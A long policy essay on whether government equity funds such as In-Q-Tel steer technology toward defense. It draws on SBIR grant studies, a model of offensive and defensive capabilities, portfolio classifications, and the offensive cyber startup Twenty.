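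Neglect of this kind has often been a reasonable risk, because skilled attackers are scarce and most small targets aren't worth their time. Suppose breaking into a small clinic takes $20,000 of expert labor and brings in $5,000. Nobody will bother to do it. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the same clinic becomes a profitable target.

AI also shortens the time users have to install a repair before attackers exploit the flaw it fixes. When a software maker publishes a repair, attackers can use it to find the flaw. One researcher used the AI model Claude Sonnet 3.5 to build working attacks within hours from published descriptions of several serious flaws and the programs' editing histories. A publicly funded tool that produces repairs faster may therefore protect Google but expose a clinic that is slow to install them.

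Their main example is the credit bureau Equifax. In March 2017 the maintainers of a free software component announced a serious flaw in it. Equifax's staff got the warning and began installing the repair within days, but they missed an old web application that nobody had listed. Attackers got in through it in May and took records on about 148 million Americans before the company noticed at the end of July. Internal auditors had advised Equifax years earlier to automate its repairs and inventory all its systems, and the company had the money and staff to do both.

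This is a serious objection, and I would not expect another flaw-finding contest to answer it.

An up-to-date inventory of its network might have saved Equifax, though a new way to find flaws would not have. Murphy and Stone note that AI software can now catalog every device and program on a network as it changes. Such software would probably have turned up the forgotten application. A fund can look for inventions like this that make other protection easier to install.

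Protection can also reach users who do nothing themselves. When a hospital rents its software as an online service, the supplier installs the fixes, so the hospital doesn't have to hire anyone to do it. Of the measures Murphy and Stone propose, an investment fund is suited only to investing in this kind of technology. They also want governments to subsidize security audits for small organizations and to let customers sue companies that lose their data through negligence.

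Even then, practical obstacles slow adoption. Every organization's network is different, so an inventory tool that works at one company has to be adapted for the next. After researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, web companies fixed it quickly, but owners of industrial equipment containing the same code had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to fix it. Some manufacturers had gone out of business, so their customers never got a fix. Start-ups with investors to satisfy also tend to sell to banks before clinics, because banks can pay.

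### Faster science for everyone

The last and most optimistic objection is that governments need not pick defensive projects at all. If well-resourced defenders always get new technology before terrorists do, faster progress widens their lead. Clancy, a research fellow at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, models this in an appendix.

New technology is usually expensive at first, so large organizations get it before small ones. Most people don't want to cause mass harm, so groups that do tend to be small. At its peak the atomic bomb project employed about one American worker in a thousand, and no terrorist group has ever built a nuclear weapon.

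In the model, science increases the stock of technological capabilities by a rate g each year. A share s of them is safe, in the sense of useful for defense, and a share o is offensive. Large organizations can use a new capability at once, and small ones must wait T years. If the stock starts at A₀, then in year t the two groups have

large: Aₜ = (1 + g)ᵗ × A₀

small: aₜ = (1 + g)ᵗ⁻ᵀ × A₀

Large organizations defend and small ones attack, so the ratio that matters is the safe capabilities of the large to the offensive capabilities of the small:

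(s × Aₜ) / (o × aₜ) = (s/o) × (1 + g)ᵀ

The ratio rises with g. Faster science improves the defenders' position even if most discoveries are offensive, because defenders are always T years ahead, and that lead gives them a larger advantage when science advances more each year.

AI may narrow that lead. Suppose it gives small groups a fraction x of the capabilities that only large organizations would otherwise have. Small groups then have aₜ + x(Aₜ − aₜ), and dividing through by Aₜ gives

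ratio = s / (o × [x + (1 − x)/(1 + g)ᵀ])

Clancy's paper misprints the first x inside the brackets as a 1. Setting x to zero should give the earlier formula, but with the 1 it does not. After the correction, the ratio still rises with g as long as x is below one, so the conclusion holds.

This illustration of the effect's size uses 20 years for T, because Clancy gives no value, and assumes that safe and offensive capabilities are equally common.

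| | Science grows 2% a year | Science grows 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives small groups nothing extra (x = 0) | 1.49 | 2.19 |
| AI closes half the gap (x = 0.5) | 1.20 | 1.37 |

Without AI, doubling the growth rate improves the ratio by 47%. When AI closes half the gap (x = 0.5), the same doubling improves it by only 15% and leaves defenders worse off than they were with slow science and no AI. At that value of x, the ratio can never exceed two, however fast science grows. AI might also shorten the wait, T. If T falls from 20 years to ten, 4% growth with no other help from AI gives a ratio of 1.48, about the same as 2% growth over 20 years.

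Training an image classifier to a certain accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that falling costs let more people build a given AI system but also let the biggest spenders build a better one, so these leaders usually encounter new capabilities first. They could use that lead to find and fix security flaws before others can exploit them with weaker systems. Pilz and colleagues add that the lead shrinks when performance nears a ceiling, that a developer loses it by publishing a model, and that in biotechnology even a much better model may not be enough for defense. The leaders are also AI companies, and their lead does not help a clinic that cannot install what they offer.

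Clancy's model fits states poorly because it assumes that large organizations only defend. If governments also attack, they have every offensive capability as soon as it exists, and the ratio is s/o however fast science advances. The ratio also leaves out how many capabilities attackers have. At 4% growth, their stock more than doubles in 20 years, and one sufficiently bad weapon might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

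A more hopeful variant is a race to safety, in which science first creates a dangerous period and later ends it, so speeding up everything shortens the period. Clancy finds some support for this in a forecasting tournament, where specialists' answers imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic killing over 1% of humanity will peak at 0.41% between 2030 and 2050 and then fall to 0.13%. But Clancy also estimates that a program that advanced science by a year would have to cut the annual risk of extinction by about 2% to lower that risk on balance. A rough guess for the actual cut, based on how fast medicine reduces ordinary mortality, is about 0.26%. Clancy's case for faster science therefore rests mainly on health and income rather than safety.

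Direction still matters in the model. The ratio is proportional to s/o, the mix of safe and offensive discoveries, so in the case where AI closes half the gap, improving the mix by 15% helps defenders as much as doubling the speed of science. Either would be hard for a single fund to achieve, but someone who accepts the model has a reason to want both.

### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement concerns facts, and programs that governments have already run can help settle it. Four questions divide the two sides:

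1. **Does the public money add anything?** Supporters think private investors neglect some protective work, but the same companies might have done it without help.
2. **Does the money go to defense?** A government can ask for protection, but its agencies also want to spy and fight, and some of what they buy will serve both purposes.
3. **Do defenders use the result first?** Supporters need hospitals and power companies to adopt a tool before attackers adapt to it. Murphy and Stone give reasons to expect the opposite wherever staff and money are short.
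4. **Would better terms change the answer?** If the trouble lies in the technology itself, no contract will cure it. If it lies in who gets the technology, when, and with how much help installing it, a funder could write those conditions into the deal.

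## Does government equity change which companies succeed?

A public fund looks for promising companies, so its companies should do better than average even if its money does nothing for them. Suppose a fund receives 600 business plans a year. Sixty come from strong companies, which each have a 50% chance of success with or without the fund's money, and 540 come from weak ones, which each have a 5% chance. On average, 57 of the 600 will succeed, or 9.5%. If the fund can tell which companies are strong and backs ten of them, about five will succeed, which is more than five times the average rate.

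In-Q-Tel has been about as selective as this imaginary fund, so we would expect it to have a good list of successes. The list is therefore weak evidence of additionality, or what the public money added. Economists have estimated additionality fairly well for small research grants and less well for public venture funds, but there are no estimates of it in the published evaluations of In-Q-Tel.

### Building a fair comparison

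Much of the best evidence concerns grants. Under the Small Business Innovation Research program (SBIR), which Congress authorized in 1982, eleven federal agencies must spend part of their outside research budgets on small companies. The government takes no shares in these companies, so SBIR results are only indirect evidence about a fund that buys shares. But the agencies rank or score the applications, and researchers can use their records to identify the losing applicants as well as the winners.

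The older method compares winners with similar companies that received nothing. In slides for the National Academies, the economist Sabrina Howell summarized two early studies that reached different conclusions. Lerner found in 1999 that winners from the mid-1980s grew more than a matched sample, but only if they had no earlier awards and were in regions with plenty of venture capital. A year later, Wallsten compared 367 winners with 90 rejected applicants and found that the grants had no measurable effect on employment and displaced private research spending. The method is weak because researchers can match companies by age, size and industry, but not by the quality of their ideas, which the officials awarding the grants could judge from the proposals.

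A scoring cutoff gets around this problem. Officials rank the applicants in a competition and fund them in order until the money runs out. If there are two awards, the company in second place gets one and the company in third place gets nothing, though the two may be nearly equal. A single pair proves little, but over many competitions the luck averages out, and the gap in later success between narrow winners and narrow losers is an estimate of the award's effect. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It works only if nobody can manipulate the ranking to move a favored company above the cutoff. The estimate also applies mainly to borderline applicants, and the best company in a competition might have succeeded without the award.

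Differences in program rules can serve the same purpose. Some states add their own money to a federal SBIR grant without holding another competition, and these policies vary by state and year. Two equally good companies may receive different amounts because of where they are. *Small Grants*, in the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous (2021), describes how Myers and Lanahan used these differences to estimate how far the benefits of publicly funded research spread to others.

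### What a small grant does

*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) applied the cutoff method to the Department of Energy's SBIR grants. Howell's later report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019), covers more than 4,500 companies that applied between 1995 and 2013. A typical competition had 11 applicants and one or two awards. Officials ranked the applicants without knowing where the cutoff would fall, because they sent their lists to a separate office.

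The first-stage award provides up to $150,000 for about nine months of proof-of-concept work. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an early version of the study, estimates that it raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. Winners also had about 19% more employees and 15% more revenue than they would have had otherwise, and they paid about 11% higher wages. Their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, rose by about 250%. The effects were larger for young companies, and the effect on patents shrank by 20% with each SBIR award a company had already won.

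The second-stage award, up to $1 million, achieved much less. It doubled weighted patents but had no statistically significant effect on employment, revenue or wages. By the averages in the 2019 report, the first award produced roughly 20 additional weighted patents per $100,000, while the second produced about two. Even these results may overstate the second award's effect. Too few companies applied for it in each competition for Howell to use the cutoff, so the winners may have been better companies to begin with.

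The best companies may not have wanted second-stage funding. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a review for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell reports that almost 40% of first-stage winners never applied for it. She also found adverse selection, with weaker companies more likely to apply. A program that keeps funding its earlier choices may therefore end up with companies that other investors don't want.

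The slides for *The causal effects of R&D grants* compare Howell's result with another cutoff study, from Italy, that found no effect. The Italian grants went to larger northern companies, which had to contribute some of their own money. Both results could be right, because Howell found stronger effects for companies that were short of finance, and a large company can use a grant to replace money it would have spent anyway.

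### Public money beside private money

Crowding out happens when public money replaces private money. If a government fund invests $1 million in a company and private investors respond by investing $1 million less, the company has no more money than it would have had without the fund, and taxpayers own a stake that private investors would have bought.

*The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) compared venture-backed companies in a range of countries. Companies with both government-sponsored and private investors raised more money than those with only private investors, and much more than those with only government-sponsored investors. Markets with more public venture money also had more venture-backed companies and more venture money per company. If public money crowded out private money, it would tend to produce the opposite pattern. But a technology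 boom could attract both kinds of investor at once, so the pattern doesn't prove that public money attracted private money.

The working paper of the same title, Brander, Du and Hellmann (2010), measures success by exits, the points at which investors can sell because the company goes public or another company buys it. Companies with a moderate share of public money did better than purely private ones, and companies with a large share did worse. The pattern remained when the economists used instrumental variables to check that it was not just a result of which companies the public funds chose. This technique relies on something that affects whether a company gets public money but has no other influence on whether it succeeds.

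The poor results came largely from investments made when private venture capital was abundant, and the good results appeared only for funds that governments supported but did not own outright. In-Q-Tel resembles the better performers because it is an independent nonprofit and supplies a small fraction of its companies' money. A large public stake in AI security companies is likely to do the least good if private investors are already competing to buy their shares.

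Canada may be an exception to the international pattern. Brander, Egan and Hellmann (2008), in *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital*, found suggestive evidence that government-backed funds there crowded out private ones and gave their companies less effective support.

### What private investors learn from a public stake

A public award can help a company raise private money by paying for a prototype that investors can examine, or by vouching for the company, which is called the certification effect. If the endorsement is what attracts investors, a government could evaluate companies and publish its verdicts without investing.

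Howell concluded that certification probably does not explain the results of the energy grants. The money itself seems to have mattered, by letting companies take their technology a step further. This weakens the case for expecting a small public stake to work mainly as a seal of approval. However, the Department of Energy was not a likely customer for most of these products, whereas an agency that might buy the product also shows investors that there may be a market for it.

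The largest body of evidence on government shareholding comes from China, where government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces this money through up to four layers of intermediate funds. At the time of investment, privately backed companies had on average produced three times more software than government-backed ones. But the government-backed companies then grew faster, and their output had risen by around 500% by the end of 2023.

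Percentage growth favors companies that start small. A company that goes from two programs to 12 grows by 500% and adds ten programs, while one that goes from six to 30 grows by only 400% but adds 24. The privately backed companies in China still finished with more software in total than the government-backed ones. But the result counts against the view that the government funds were merely wasting money on favorites, since the companies they backed also produced substantially more software than companies without any venture funding.

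Among companies that received both government and private investment, 71% got the government money first. The order alone is weak evidence of influence, because government funds may invest at an earlier stage. A more useful comparison is between companies whose shares a government fund bought directly and companies that received public money through another fund. Private investors were much more likely to follow the direct purchases. Both groups had public money, but officials had picked only the first group themselves. The difference was greatest for companies with little software, which investors had the least information about.

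That looks like certification, but it is less clear what the officials were certifying. Beraja and colleagues suggest that officials may be good at finding companies that fit the government's future policies, but allow that investors may have been paying for political connections. Their study describes patterns without using a cutoff or other natural experiment to test cause and effect, and they say more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the spending. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* reports that American critics of state stakes in AI companies point to the waste and corruption in China's earlier chip funds.

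### Telling companies what to make

Besides helping companies grow, a government that wants defensive technology has to get them to make something they otherwise wouldn't, or at least to make it sooner. The best test of this comes from the US Air Force's 2018 reform of its SBIR competitions. Until then, the Air Force had told companies what to propose, often in great detail. One topic asked for a durable, electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. After the reform, it also ran "open" competitions, in which companies could propose whatever they thought it might need.

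*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared narrow winners with narrow losers under both sets of rules. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, so no single evaluator could decide which proposals scored above the cutoff. The working paper (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2021) describes a sample of 7,300 proposals from 3,200 companies from 2017 to 2019, and a longer record going back to 2003. The effects in this table come from *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, the economists' own summary in Microeconomic Insights. The typical chances follow from the percentages it reports.

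| Later outcome | Typical chance | Effect of an open award | Effect of a conventional award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contract outside SBIR | 16% | +11 points | No gain |
| Venture capital investment | 7% | +12 points | No gain |
| Patent | 11% | +9 points | No gain |

The only effect of the conventional awards was to raise a company's chance of winning another SBIR award. Critics call companies that depend on such awards "SBIR mills". The lack of other effects was not due to measuring too soon, because conventional awards from 2003 to 2017 had not produced them either.

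Open competitions attracted companies about half as old and half as large as conventional competitions did, so the larger effects of open awards may have come from the companies rather than the rules. The economists tested this in several ways. Among 507 companies that applied to both kinds of competition, winning an open award still had much larger effects. Conventional topics also did better when they were vaguer, which the economists measured by how much the proposals for a topic differed. Two other defense programs reformed their contracting and recruited similar young companies but kept specific topics, and their effects were smaller than those of the open competitions.

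This is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to steer technology, because the economists found no measurable benefit from awards that told companies what to make. The awards that worked let companies choose. The economists favor the explanation that companies know about technical opportunities the Air Force has not noticed. Hospitals and power companies may well miss such opportunities too, because they cannot ask for a kind of protection they have never heard of.

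But the Department of Energy also set topics for its grants, such as "Solar Powered Water Desalination", and its first-stage awards had large effects. Howell and colleagues attribute part of the difference between energy and defense to repeat winners, who are more entrenched in defense. Another difference is that the desalination topic specifies a problem and leaves the engineering open, whereas the silver-paint topic comes close to specifying the product. A competition to protect hospital networks from intruders would be more like the desalination topic. On this evidence, a government can probably choose the problem if it lets companies choose the solution and keeps bringing in new companies.

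The Air Force results are also limited because they measure adoption indirectly. The economists counted a technology as adopted if the company received a non-SBIR defense contract of more than $50,000 within two years. This is a reasonable proxy, but the contract may have been for another product, and it does not show that anybody used what they bought.

### What the reviews of In-Q-Tel found

The 2001 outside review of In-Q-Tel was the fourth in two years, according to Government Executive's *CIA startup technology firm gets cautious thumbs-up* (2001). Congress ordered the review and the CIA chose the reviewer, as Route Fifty's *Study says CIA's In-Q-Tel is on right track, but needs fine-tuning* (2001) reported. Business Executives for National Security, a nonprofit, conducted the review and wrote the report, *Accelerating the Acquisition and Implementation of New Technologies for Intelligence*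 (2001). Its team of 30 executives from technology, venture capital, banking and law conducted over 100 interviews in six months.

Several panelists were skeptical at first, and some worked for firms that could see In-Q-Tel as a competitor. The panel still called In-Q-Tel's progress "impressive for a two-year-old venture". By then it had evaluated more than 750 plans, chosen 23 projects, and put three products into pilot use at the CIA. Its companies told the panel that without In-Q-Tel, the paperwork would have kept them from considering government work.

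The panel had no agreed standard for measuring In-Q-Tel's success. Congress, the CIA and the fund each defined success differently, and two successive sets of performance measures had failed to keep up with the fund's changes. The panel proposed judging In-Q-Tel by how much it sped up the delivery of technology to the CIA, whether products reached regular use, and whether the fund was on the way to supporting itself. The first criterion tests additionality because it implies a comparison with what the agency would have managed alone. It was too early to apply that test in 2001, and the panel recommended a full assessment in 2004.

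In *Government Venture Capital* (2004), Michael Belko, an Air Force captain, examined additionality by interviewing people at 13 of the companies, in meetings that In-Q-Tel's staff helped arrange. Some companies had not been looking for government customers. Others had a suitable product but could not find the right people in the intelligence agencies. They valued In-Q-Tel's money, contacts, and technical examination of their products, as one would expect if certification mattered.

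These interviews are good evidence of how In-Q-Tel could make a difference, but poor evidence of how often it does. In-Q-Tel had funded all 13 companies, so they had good reason to speak well of it, and Belko had no comparison group of companies that the fund had turned away. A company that says it would never have found the CIA without In-Q-Tel may be right, but some of the rejected companies may have found it on their own.

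The figures for private money per public dollar have the same defect, because they include private money that would have come anyway. In 2001 the panel reported that In-Q-Tel had "leveraged" $2.15 for every dollar it spent on equity and development. The later figures of $11 and $40 are much higher, though they may not have been counted the same way. Even if they were, the rise wouldn't show that In-Q-Tel's influence had grown. Suppose a company raises $1 million from In-Q-Tel and $40 million from private investors, who would have put in $39 million without it. The reported ratio is 40 to one, but In-Q-Tel attracted only $1 million of extra private money, so the true ratio is one to one. A rising ratio might even mean that the fund is buying smaller stakes in companies that need it less.

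Company growth may also not be the right test for In-Q-Tel. Smith calls it a strategic investor, not a venture capital firm, with a model borrowed from the investment arms of companies such as Intel and Disney. A company could go public without the CIA using its software, or fail after the CIA had got what it needed.

Other federal funds have left even less to study. NASA established one, Red Planet Capital, in 2006, and the White House budget office moved to end its funding in the next budget cycle. Osama (2008) wrote in *Washington Goes to Sand Hill Road* that the federal funds were operating with "little or no evidence of actual benefits and goal achievement". Osama had been on the team that helped propose the Army's fund, so this criticism did not come from an opponent of such funds.

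To isolate In-Q-Tel's effect, researchers would need its ranked list of finalists, including the rejected ones, and several years of records on what became of each. They would also need to know which products the agencies bought, and some of that is presumably secret.

### From company growth to the direction of technology

Even a perfect study of companies' growth, sales and patents would not show whether their products protect anyone. Howell notes that she could not see which technologies were covered by the patents of the companies she studied. A similar count of computer security patents would give equal weight to a patent on an intrusion detector and a patent on a way to evade it.

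The Air Force study's main example is Anduril, a defense technology company that won its first government contract through an open competition in 2019. By 2024 it had more than $750 million in defense contracts and was one of two companies the government had selected to build a new combat aircraft. This is a striking success for a program that aims to bring new suppliers to the military, but the economists did not set out to determine whether it helped defenders more than attackers.

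The Chinese data do include industries, and they show little difference between public and private investment. AI companies received 23% of the government funds' investment and 21% of the private funds'. Four of the top five industries were the same for both. Categories like "software and information technology services" are too broad to separate attack from defense, but the data give no sign that public ownership by itself changes where money goes.

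The research still bears on steering because a fund can change when a technology arrives only if it can change the prospects of the company developing it. Public money appears able to do this when it goes early, and in small amounts, to young companies that are short of cash. A start-up with a cheap security product for clinics might fit that description. Public money would probably add little protection if it went to an established security firm with banks for customers and several venture funds bidding for its shares, even if the firm did well afterwards.

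The net effect is D − A, where D is how many months sooner defenders get a technology and A is how many months sooner attackers get it. A study of growth can offer a hint about D but no information about A. If a grant lets a company finish a flaw-finding tool a year early and the company sells it to anyone, its revenue rises whether the buyers repair systems or break into them.

Researchers could get closer with existing records. SBIR competitions have published topics, so an economist could select those aimed at protection and compare how many hospitals, utilities or agencies use the products of narrow winners and narrow losers. This would estimate D much better than revenue does. Attackers' use would still be harder to measure, because criminals and intelligence services do not report which tools they adopt.

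## What state funds have bought: offense and defense in their portfolios

Governments use the word "defense" for nearly everything their armed forces buy, including both long-range missiles and bandages. A fund can therefore serve national defense well for decades without buying much protective technology. Determining whether public funds have favored protection requires looking at what the companies they invest in make.

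### Sorting products by what they do

A workable rule is to ask what a product mainly does, and what a hostile owner could do with it:

- A product is **protective** if it mainly prevents, detects or repairs harm, and a hostile owner would gain little from it.
- It is **offensive** if it mainly injures people, destroys things or breaks into other people's systems.
- It is **general-purpose** if it mainly does something else, so that its effect depends on who uses it and for what.

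The owner's nationality doesn't affect how a product is classified, for the same reason that it made sense to drop Bostrom's exception for responsible countries. The owner's stated purpose doesn't affect it either. Armies say that their missiles deter attack, and even if they're right, a rule that accepted this would class nearly every weapon as protective. The rule applies to products rather than companies because one company can sell both a shield and a missile.

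The table applies it to some of In-Q-Tel's better-known investments.

| Company | Product | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Keyhole | Digital maps and aerial images, later Google Earth | General-purpose |
| Palantir | Software that combines and searches large collections of data | General-purpose |
| ICEYE | Satellites that make radar images of the ground | General-purpose |
| Bounce Imaging | A ball of cameras that police or soldiers throw into a room | General-purpose |
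| Recorded Future | Software that searches the internet for signs of threats | General-purpose |
| ArcSight | Software that compares security records to spot intruders | Protective |
| FireEye | Software that detects malicious programs | Protective |
| Anduril | Systems for stopping hostile drones | Protective |
| Anduril | Missiles and explosive drones | Offensive |
| Twenty | Software for breaking into adversaries' networks | Offensive |

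Most of the well-known companies in these portfolios make general-purpose products. Palantir's software can help a bank trace fraud or an army choose targets. Bounce Imaging's camera may save a police officer's life, but it would be equally useful to a gang raiding a house.

Even the protective companies in these portfolios can give attackers tools without meaning to. FireEye, whose main product was protective, kept a set of attack tools for testing its customers' networks, and in 2020 hackers working for a foreign state stole them. The company then published ways to detect the tools.

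Anduril is harder to classify because its products changed after In-Q-Tel invested. Its early business was border surveillance towers. It is now one of four companies in a low-cost missile program that the Department of War, the Pentagon's new name, announced in 2026. According to Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026), it is also building a factory in Ohio for drones and loitering munitions, which are explosive drones that circle until they find a target. An official who had applied the rule at the start would have seen a sensor company. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, and a small shareholder with a non-voting observer on the board can do little about it.

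In-Q-Tel also looks for purely protective products. In slides on battlefield medicine, In-Q-Tel (2026) lists needs such as controlling bleeding at the point of injury and keeping wounded people alive for one to three days when nobody can evacuate them. An adversary could use equipment that meets these needs for little besides treating its own soldiers, and a rural ambulance service might want it too.

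### What secrecy hides

Nobody outside the government can extend the table to the whole portfolio. In 2016, when In-Q-Tel had invested in more than 300 companies, the Wall Street Journal published a list of the 234 it could identify. The archive site The Memory Hole 2 has preserved the list.

The unknown companies could change the protective share considerably. Suppose there were exactly 300 investments and 94 of the 234 known ones, or 40%, were protective. The true share would be 31% if none of the 66 unknown companies made protective products and 53% if all of them did. There is also no reason to expect the secret investments to resemble the public ones, since the government presumably has more need to hide a tool for spying than one for detecting viruses.

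A count of companies also gives a $250,000 investment the same weight as one of $3 million. In-Q-Tel doesn't publish what it pays for each stake or in total. German estimated from tax filings that it had invested at least $1.8 billion in more than 800 companies over 25 years.

For general-purpose products, the most damaging information gap is who uses them. The chief executive of one In-Q-Tel company, which makes a microphone that clips onto a back tooth, told German, "I'm not selling it to anybody who I can say I'm selling it to." Rescuers used the microphone in helicopters after Hurricane Harvey in 2017, so it has helped to protect people, but who else uses it and for what purposes is secret.

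### Who chooses the companies

The Journal also found that nearly half of In-Q-Tel's 11 trustees had financial connections to companies the fund had invested in, according to Szoldra's summary in *Some of the people investing the CIA's money in startups*. At least 17 investments involved such a link, and in three cases a trustee sat on the boards of both In-Q-Tel and the company.

One of these companies was Forterra Systems, a California virtual reality start-up that needed money and whose products had little commercial appeal. According to the opening of the Journal's article, which the military news site SOFREP reposted, In-Q-Tel invested in 2007, partly because a man on both boards recommended it. Forterra then made some tools useful to the military and won government contracts. The article also says that officials at In-Q-Tel regard it as independent, but that it runs almost all its investment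 decisions by the CIA.

In-Q-Tel replied that it needs people with deep connections in the technology industry to find the best products, which makes such conflicts hard to avoid. Its rules let trustees recommend companies they have ties to, but they must disclose the tie to In-Q-Tel and the CIA and stay out of any review or vote. These rules are a reasonable safeguard against a trustee approving a bad deal. They do less about the recommendation itself, which is a large advantage at a fund that has backed about one in sixty of the companies it evaluates.

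Critics have also objected that In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit, pays its chief executive a $2 million salary. Sue Gordon, the CIA officer who led In-Q-Tel's creation, answered that the head of the weapons maker Northrop Grumman earns far more.

None of this shows that the investments were poor, and Forterra seems to have delivered something the military wanted. Personal ties don't obviously favor offense over protection. But they also influence which companies a fund examines, and they have nothing to do with who needs protecting.

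Other public investors face similar complaints. In August 2026, Senator Warren's office asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate awards made since January 2025 (*Letter to DoD IG re Corruption in Pentagon Awards Process*, 2026). Her office complained that the Office of Strategic Capital, a separate Pentagon investment office, had barely explained how it keeps its decisions free of conflicts of interest.

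### Twenty, a company that sells attack

Former military hackers and security professionals founded the cyber startup Twenty in 2024, betting that the Pentagon would soon hack its adversaries more often. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025) traces the name, also written XX, to the Double-Cross System, a British counterespionage operation in the Second World War. Several founders came from Palo Alto Networks, a large seller of protective software. Chief executive Joseph Lin had been a vice president there, according to Washington Technology's *Twenty closes $100M Series B round for offensive cyber tech development*.

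Twenty, based in Arlington, Virginia, uses AI to automate and speed up breaking into computer networks. It says its systems cover every stage of an offensive operation and leave the judgment to people. "We were founded to industrialize cyber warfare," Lin said in Axios' *Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion*.

In the summer of 2025 Twenty signed contracts worth up to $12.6 million. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reports that the customer was US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's cyber operations, and that Twenty also had a $240,000 research contract with the Navy. That November Twenty (2025) announced that it had raised $38 million in total. The venture firm Caffeinated Capital led the latest round, and In-Q-Tel took part.

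Seven months later, in June 2026, Twenty's *America's First VC-Backed Cyber Warfare Startup Raises $100M Series B* (2026) announced another $100 million at a $1 billion valuation. The venture firm Accel led the round. The announcement lists In-Q-Tel as an early backer but does not name it among the new investors. Virginia Business reported that the company has not disclosed its revenue, staff size or number of customers.

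In-Q-Tel probably supplied a small share of Twenty's funding. An investment of $3 million, the top of its usual range, would have been about 8% of the first $38 million Twenty raised and 2% of the $138 million raised so far. Twenty might well have raised the rest without In-Q-Tel.

But there is reason to think In-Q-Tel's backing counted for more here than it would have in an ordinary security company. The Next Web's *A startup that builds offensive cyber weapons just became a $1bn unicorn* points out that the computer security industry overwhelmingly sells defense. Few investors had experience with a start-up that openly sold offensive tools and kept its customers secret, so the approval of a fund close to those customers would have been informative. The argument for public investment assumes that private markets neglect defense, but here the private market favored defense and the public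 fund backed offense.

### Is stopping attackers at the source protection?

Lin would reject that description. Twenty holds that disrupting attackers before they strike protects everyone they would have hit, and Lin argued this in January 2026 at a House subcommittee hearing titled "Defense through Offense". His full argument is in the hearing's written statements, which begin with the *Testimony of Frank Cilluffo* (2026).

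Supporters of offensive hacking argue that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have learned that they face few consequences for hacking the United States. Chinese groups have entered American telephone companies (the Salt Typhoon campaign) and water and power systems (Volt Typhoon). Washington, fearing escalation, has mostly responded with warnings, indictments and modest sanctions, and the attacks have grown. Supporters say the United States should wreck the servers that hackers are preparing, just as it would stop a terrorist cell that was still building a bomb. The hackers would then have to rebuild, which would make each attack more expensive.

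This is a better argument than the usual claim that weapons keep the peace, and it fits the measure of net effect, D − A. Suppose an operation destroys a group's servers and delays its attacks by three months, so A is −3. If defenders' tools arrive no sooner, D is zero, and the net effect is 0 − (−3), a gain of three months. An offensive product can therefore help defenders. But the gain disappears if other groups learn a technique from the operation that brings their attacks forward by more than three months.

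There is some evidence that single operations of this kind succeed, but hardly any on what constant disruption would achieve. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the subcommittee that Cyber Command had repeatedly disrupted adversaries when given the chance. Drew Bagley of the security company CrowdStrike agreed that disruption helps but complained that it happens far too rarely. In 2017 his company proposed taking down one botnet, a network of hijacked computers, every week, and nobody has come close to that rate. Bagley also said that deterrence is difficult to measure.

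Lin (2026), in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, cites an FBI estimate that Chinese hackers would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by at least fifty to one, even if all the staff worked on China. That estimate supports his case for automation. But he also explains that these hackers often get in through known flaws, old administrative systems and ordinary weaknesses in devices such as routers. This undercuts his case for destroying hackers' servers, because destroying one hacker's server leaves those weaknesses in place for the next hacker, while repairing them would stop both.

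The other witnesses also wanted more offensive action, but none of them thought it could replace protection. Bagley compared it to a police crackdown, during which people should still lock their doors at night. Cilluffo, who directs a cybersecurity institute at Auburn University, said that offense alone would not protect the country, and that when the government acts abroad, its civilian cybersecurity agency must defend networks at home. Adversaries may answer an American operation by attacking a hospital or a water plant, which would harm those with the weakest defenses.

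Twenty's software is also not limited to stopping attacks. A tool that gets the military into a hostile hacker's server could get it into a power company's control systems. Cilluffo mentioned reports that hacking had accompanied the American military operation in Venezuela. It is not publicly known whether Twenty was involved, and Lin has declined to describe the company's contracts. Attack tools can also leak, as a Windows flaw that the NSA had kept secret did before the WannaCry attack.

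Twenty's product therefore belongs in the offensive class, though some uses of it may protect people. Lin himself urged Congress to ask sensible questions to find out: how often the government had authorized preemptive operations, whether they shortened the time hackers stayed in American networks, and whether hostile campaigns had to scale back or rebuild. He wanted the answers given "on a classified basis", so the public could not check them.

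### The October 2026 agreement

In-Q-Tel began by serving the CIA's needs, and military needs now make up a larger share of its work. In May 2026 chief executive Steve Bowsher said the fund would make fewer, larger investments in areas such as autonomous systems, military supply in contested territory and critical infrastructure. He said in Axios' *In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage* (2026) that the government should buy many more "cheap, unmanned things". The Army's center for developing weapons and ammunition has also become a partner, according to the U.S. Army's *Armaments Center partners with IQT to boost national security innovation*.

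The agreement that the Pentagon announced in October 2026, with the CIA and In-Q-Tel, goes further in the same direction. The official release, *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters*, lists the six fields in which In-Q-Tel will look for companies, all of them priorities of the department:

- applied artificial intelligence
- biomanufacturing
- contested logistics, or supplying troops whom an enemy is trying to cut off
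- quantum and battlefield information dominance
- scaled directed energy, meaning lasers and similar weapons
- scaled hypersonics, meaning very fast missiles and aircraft

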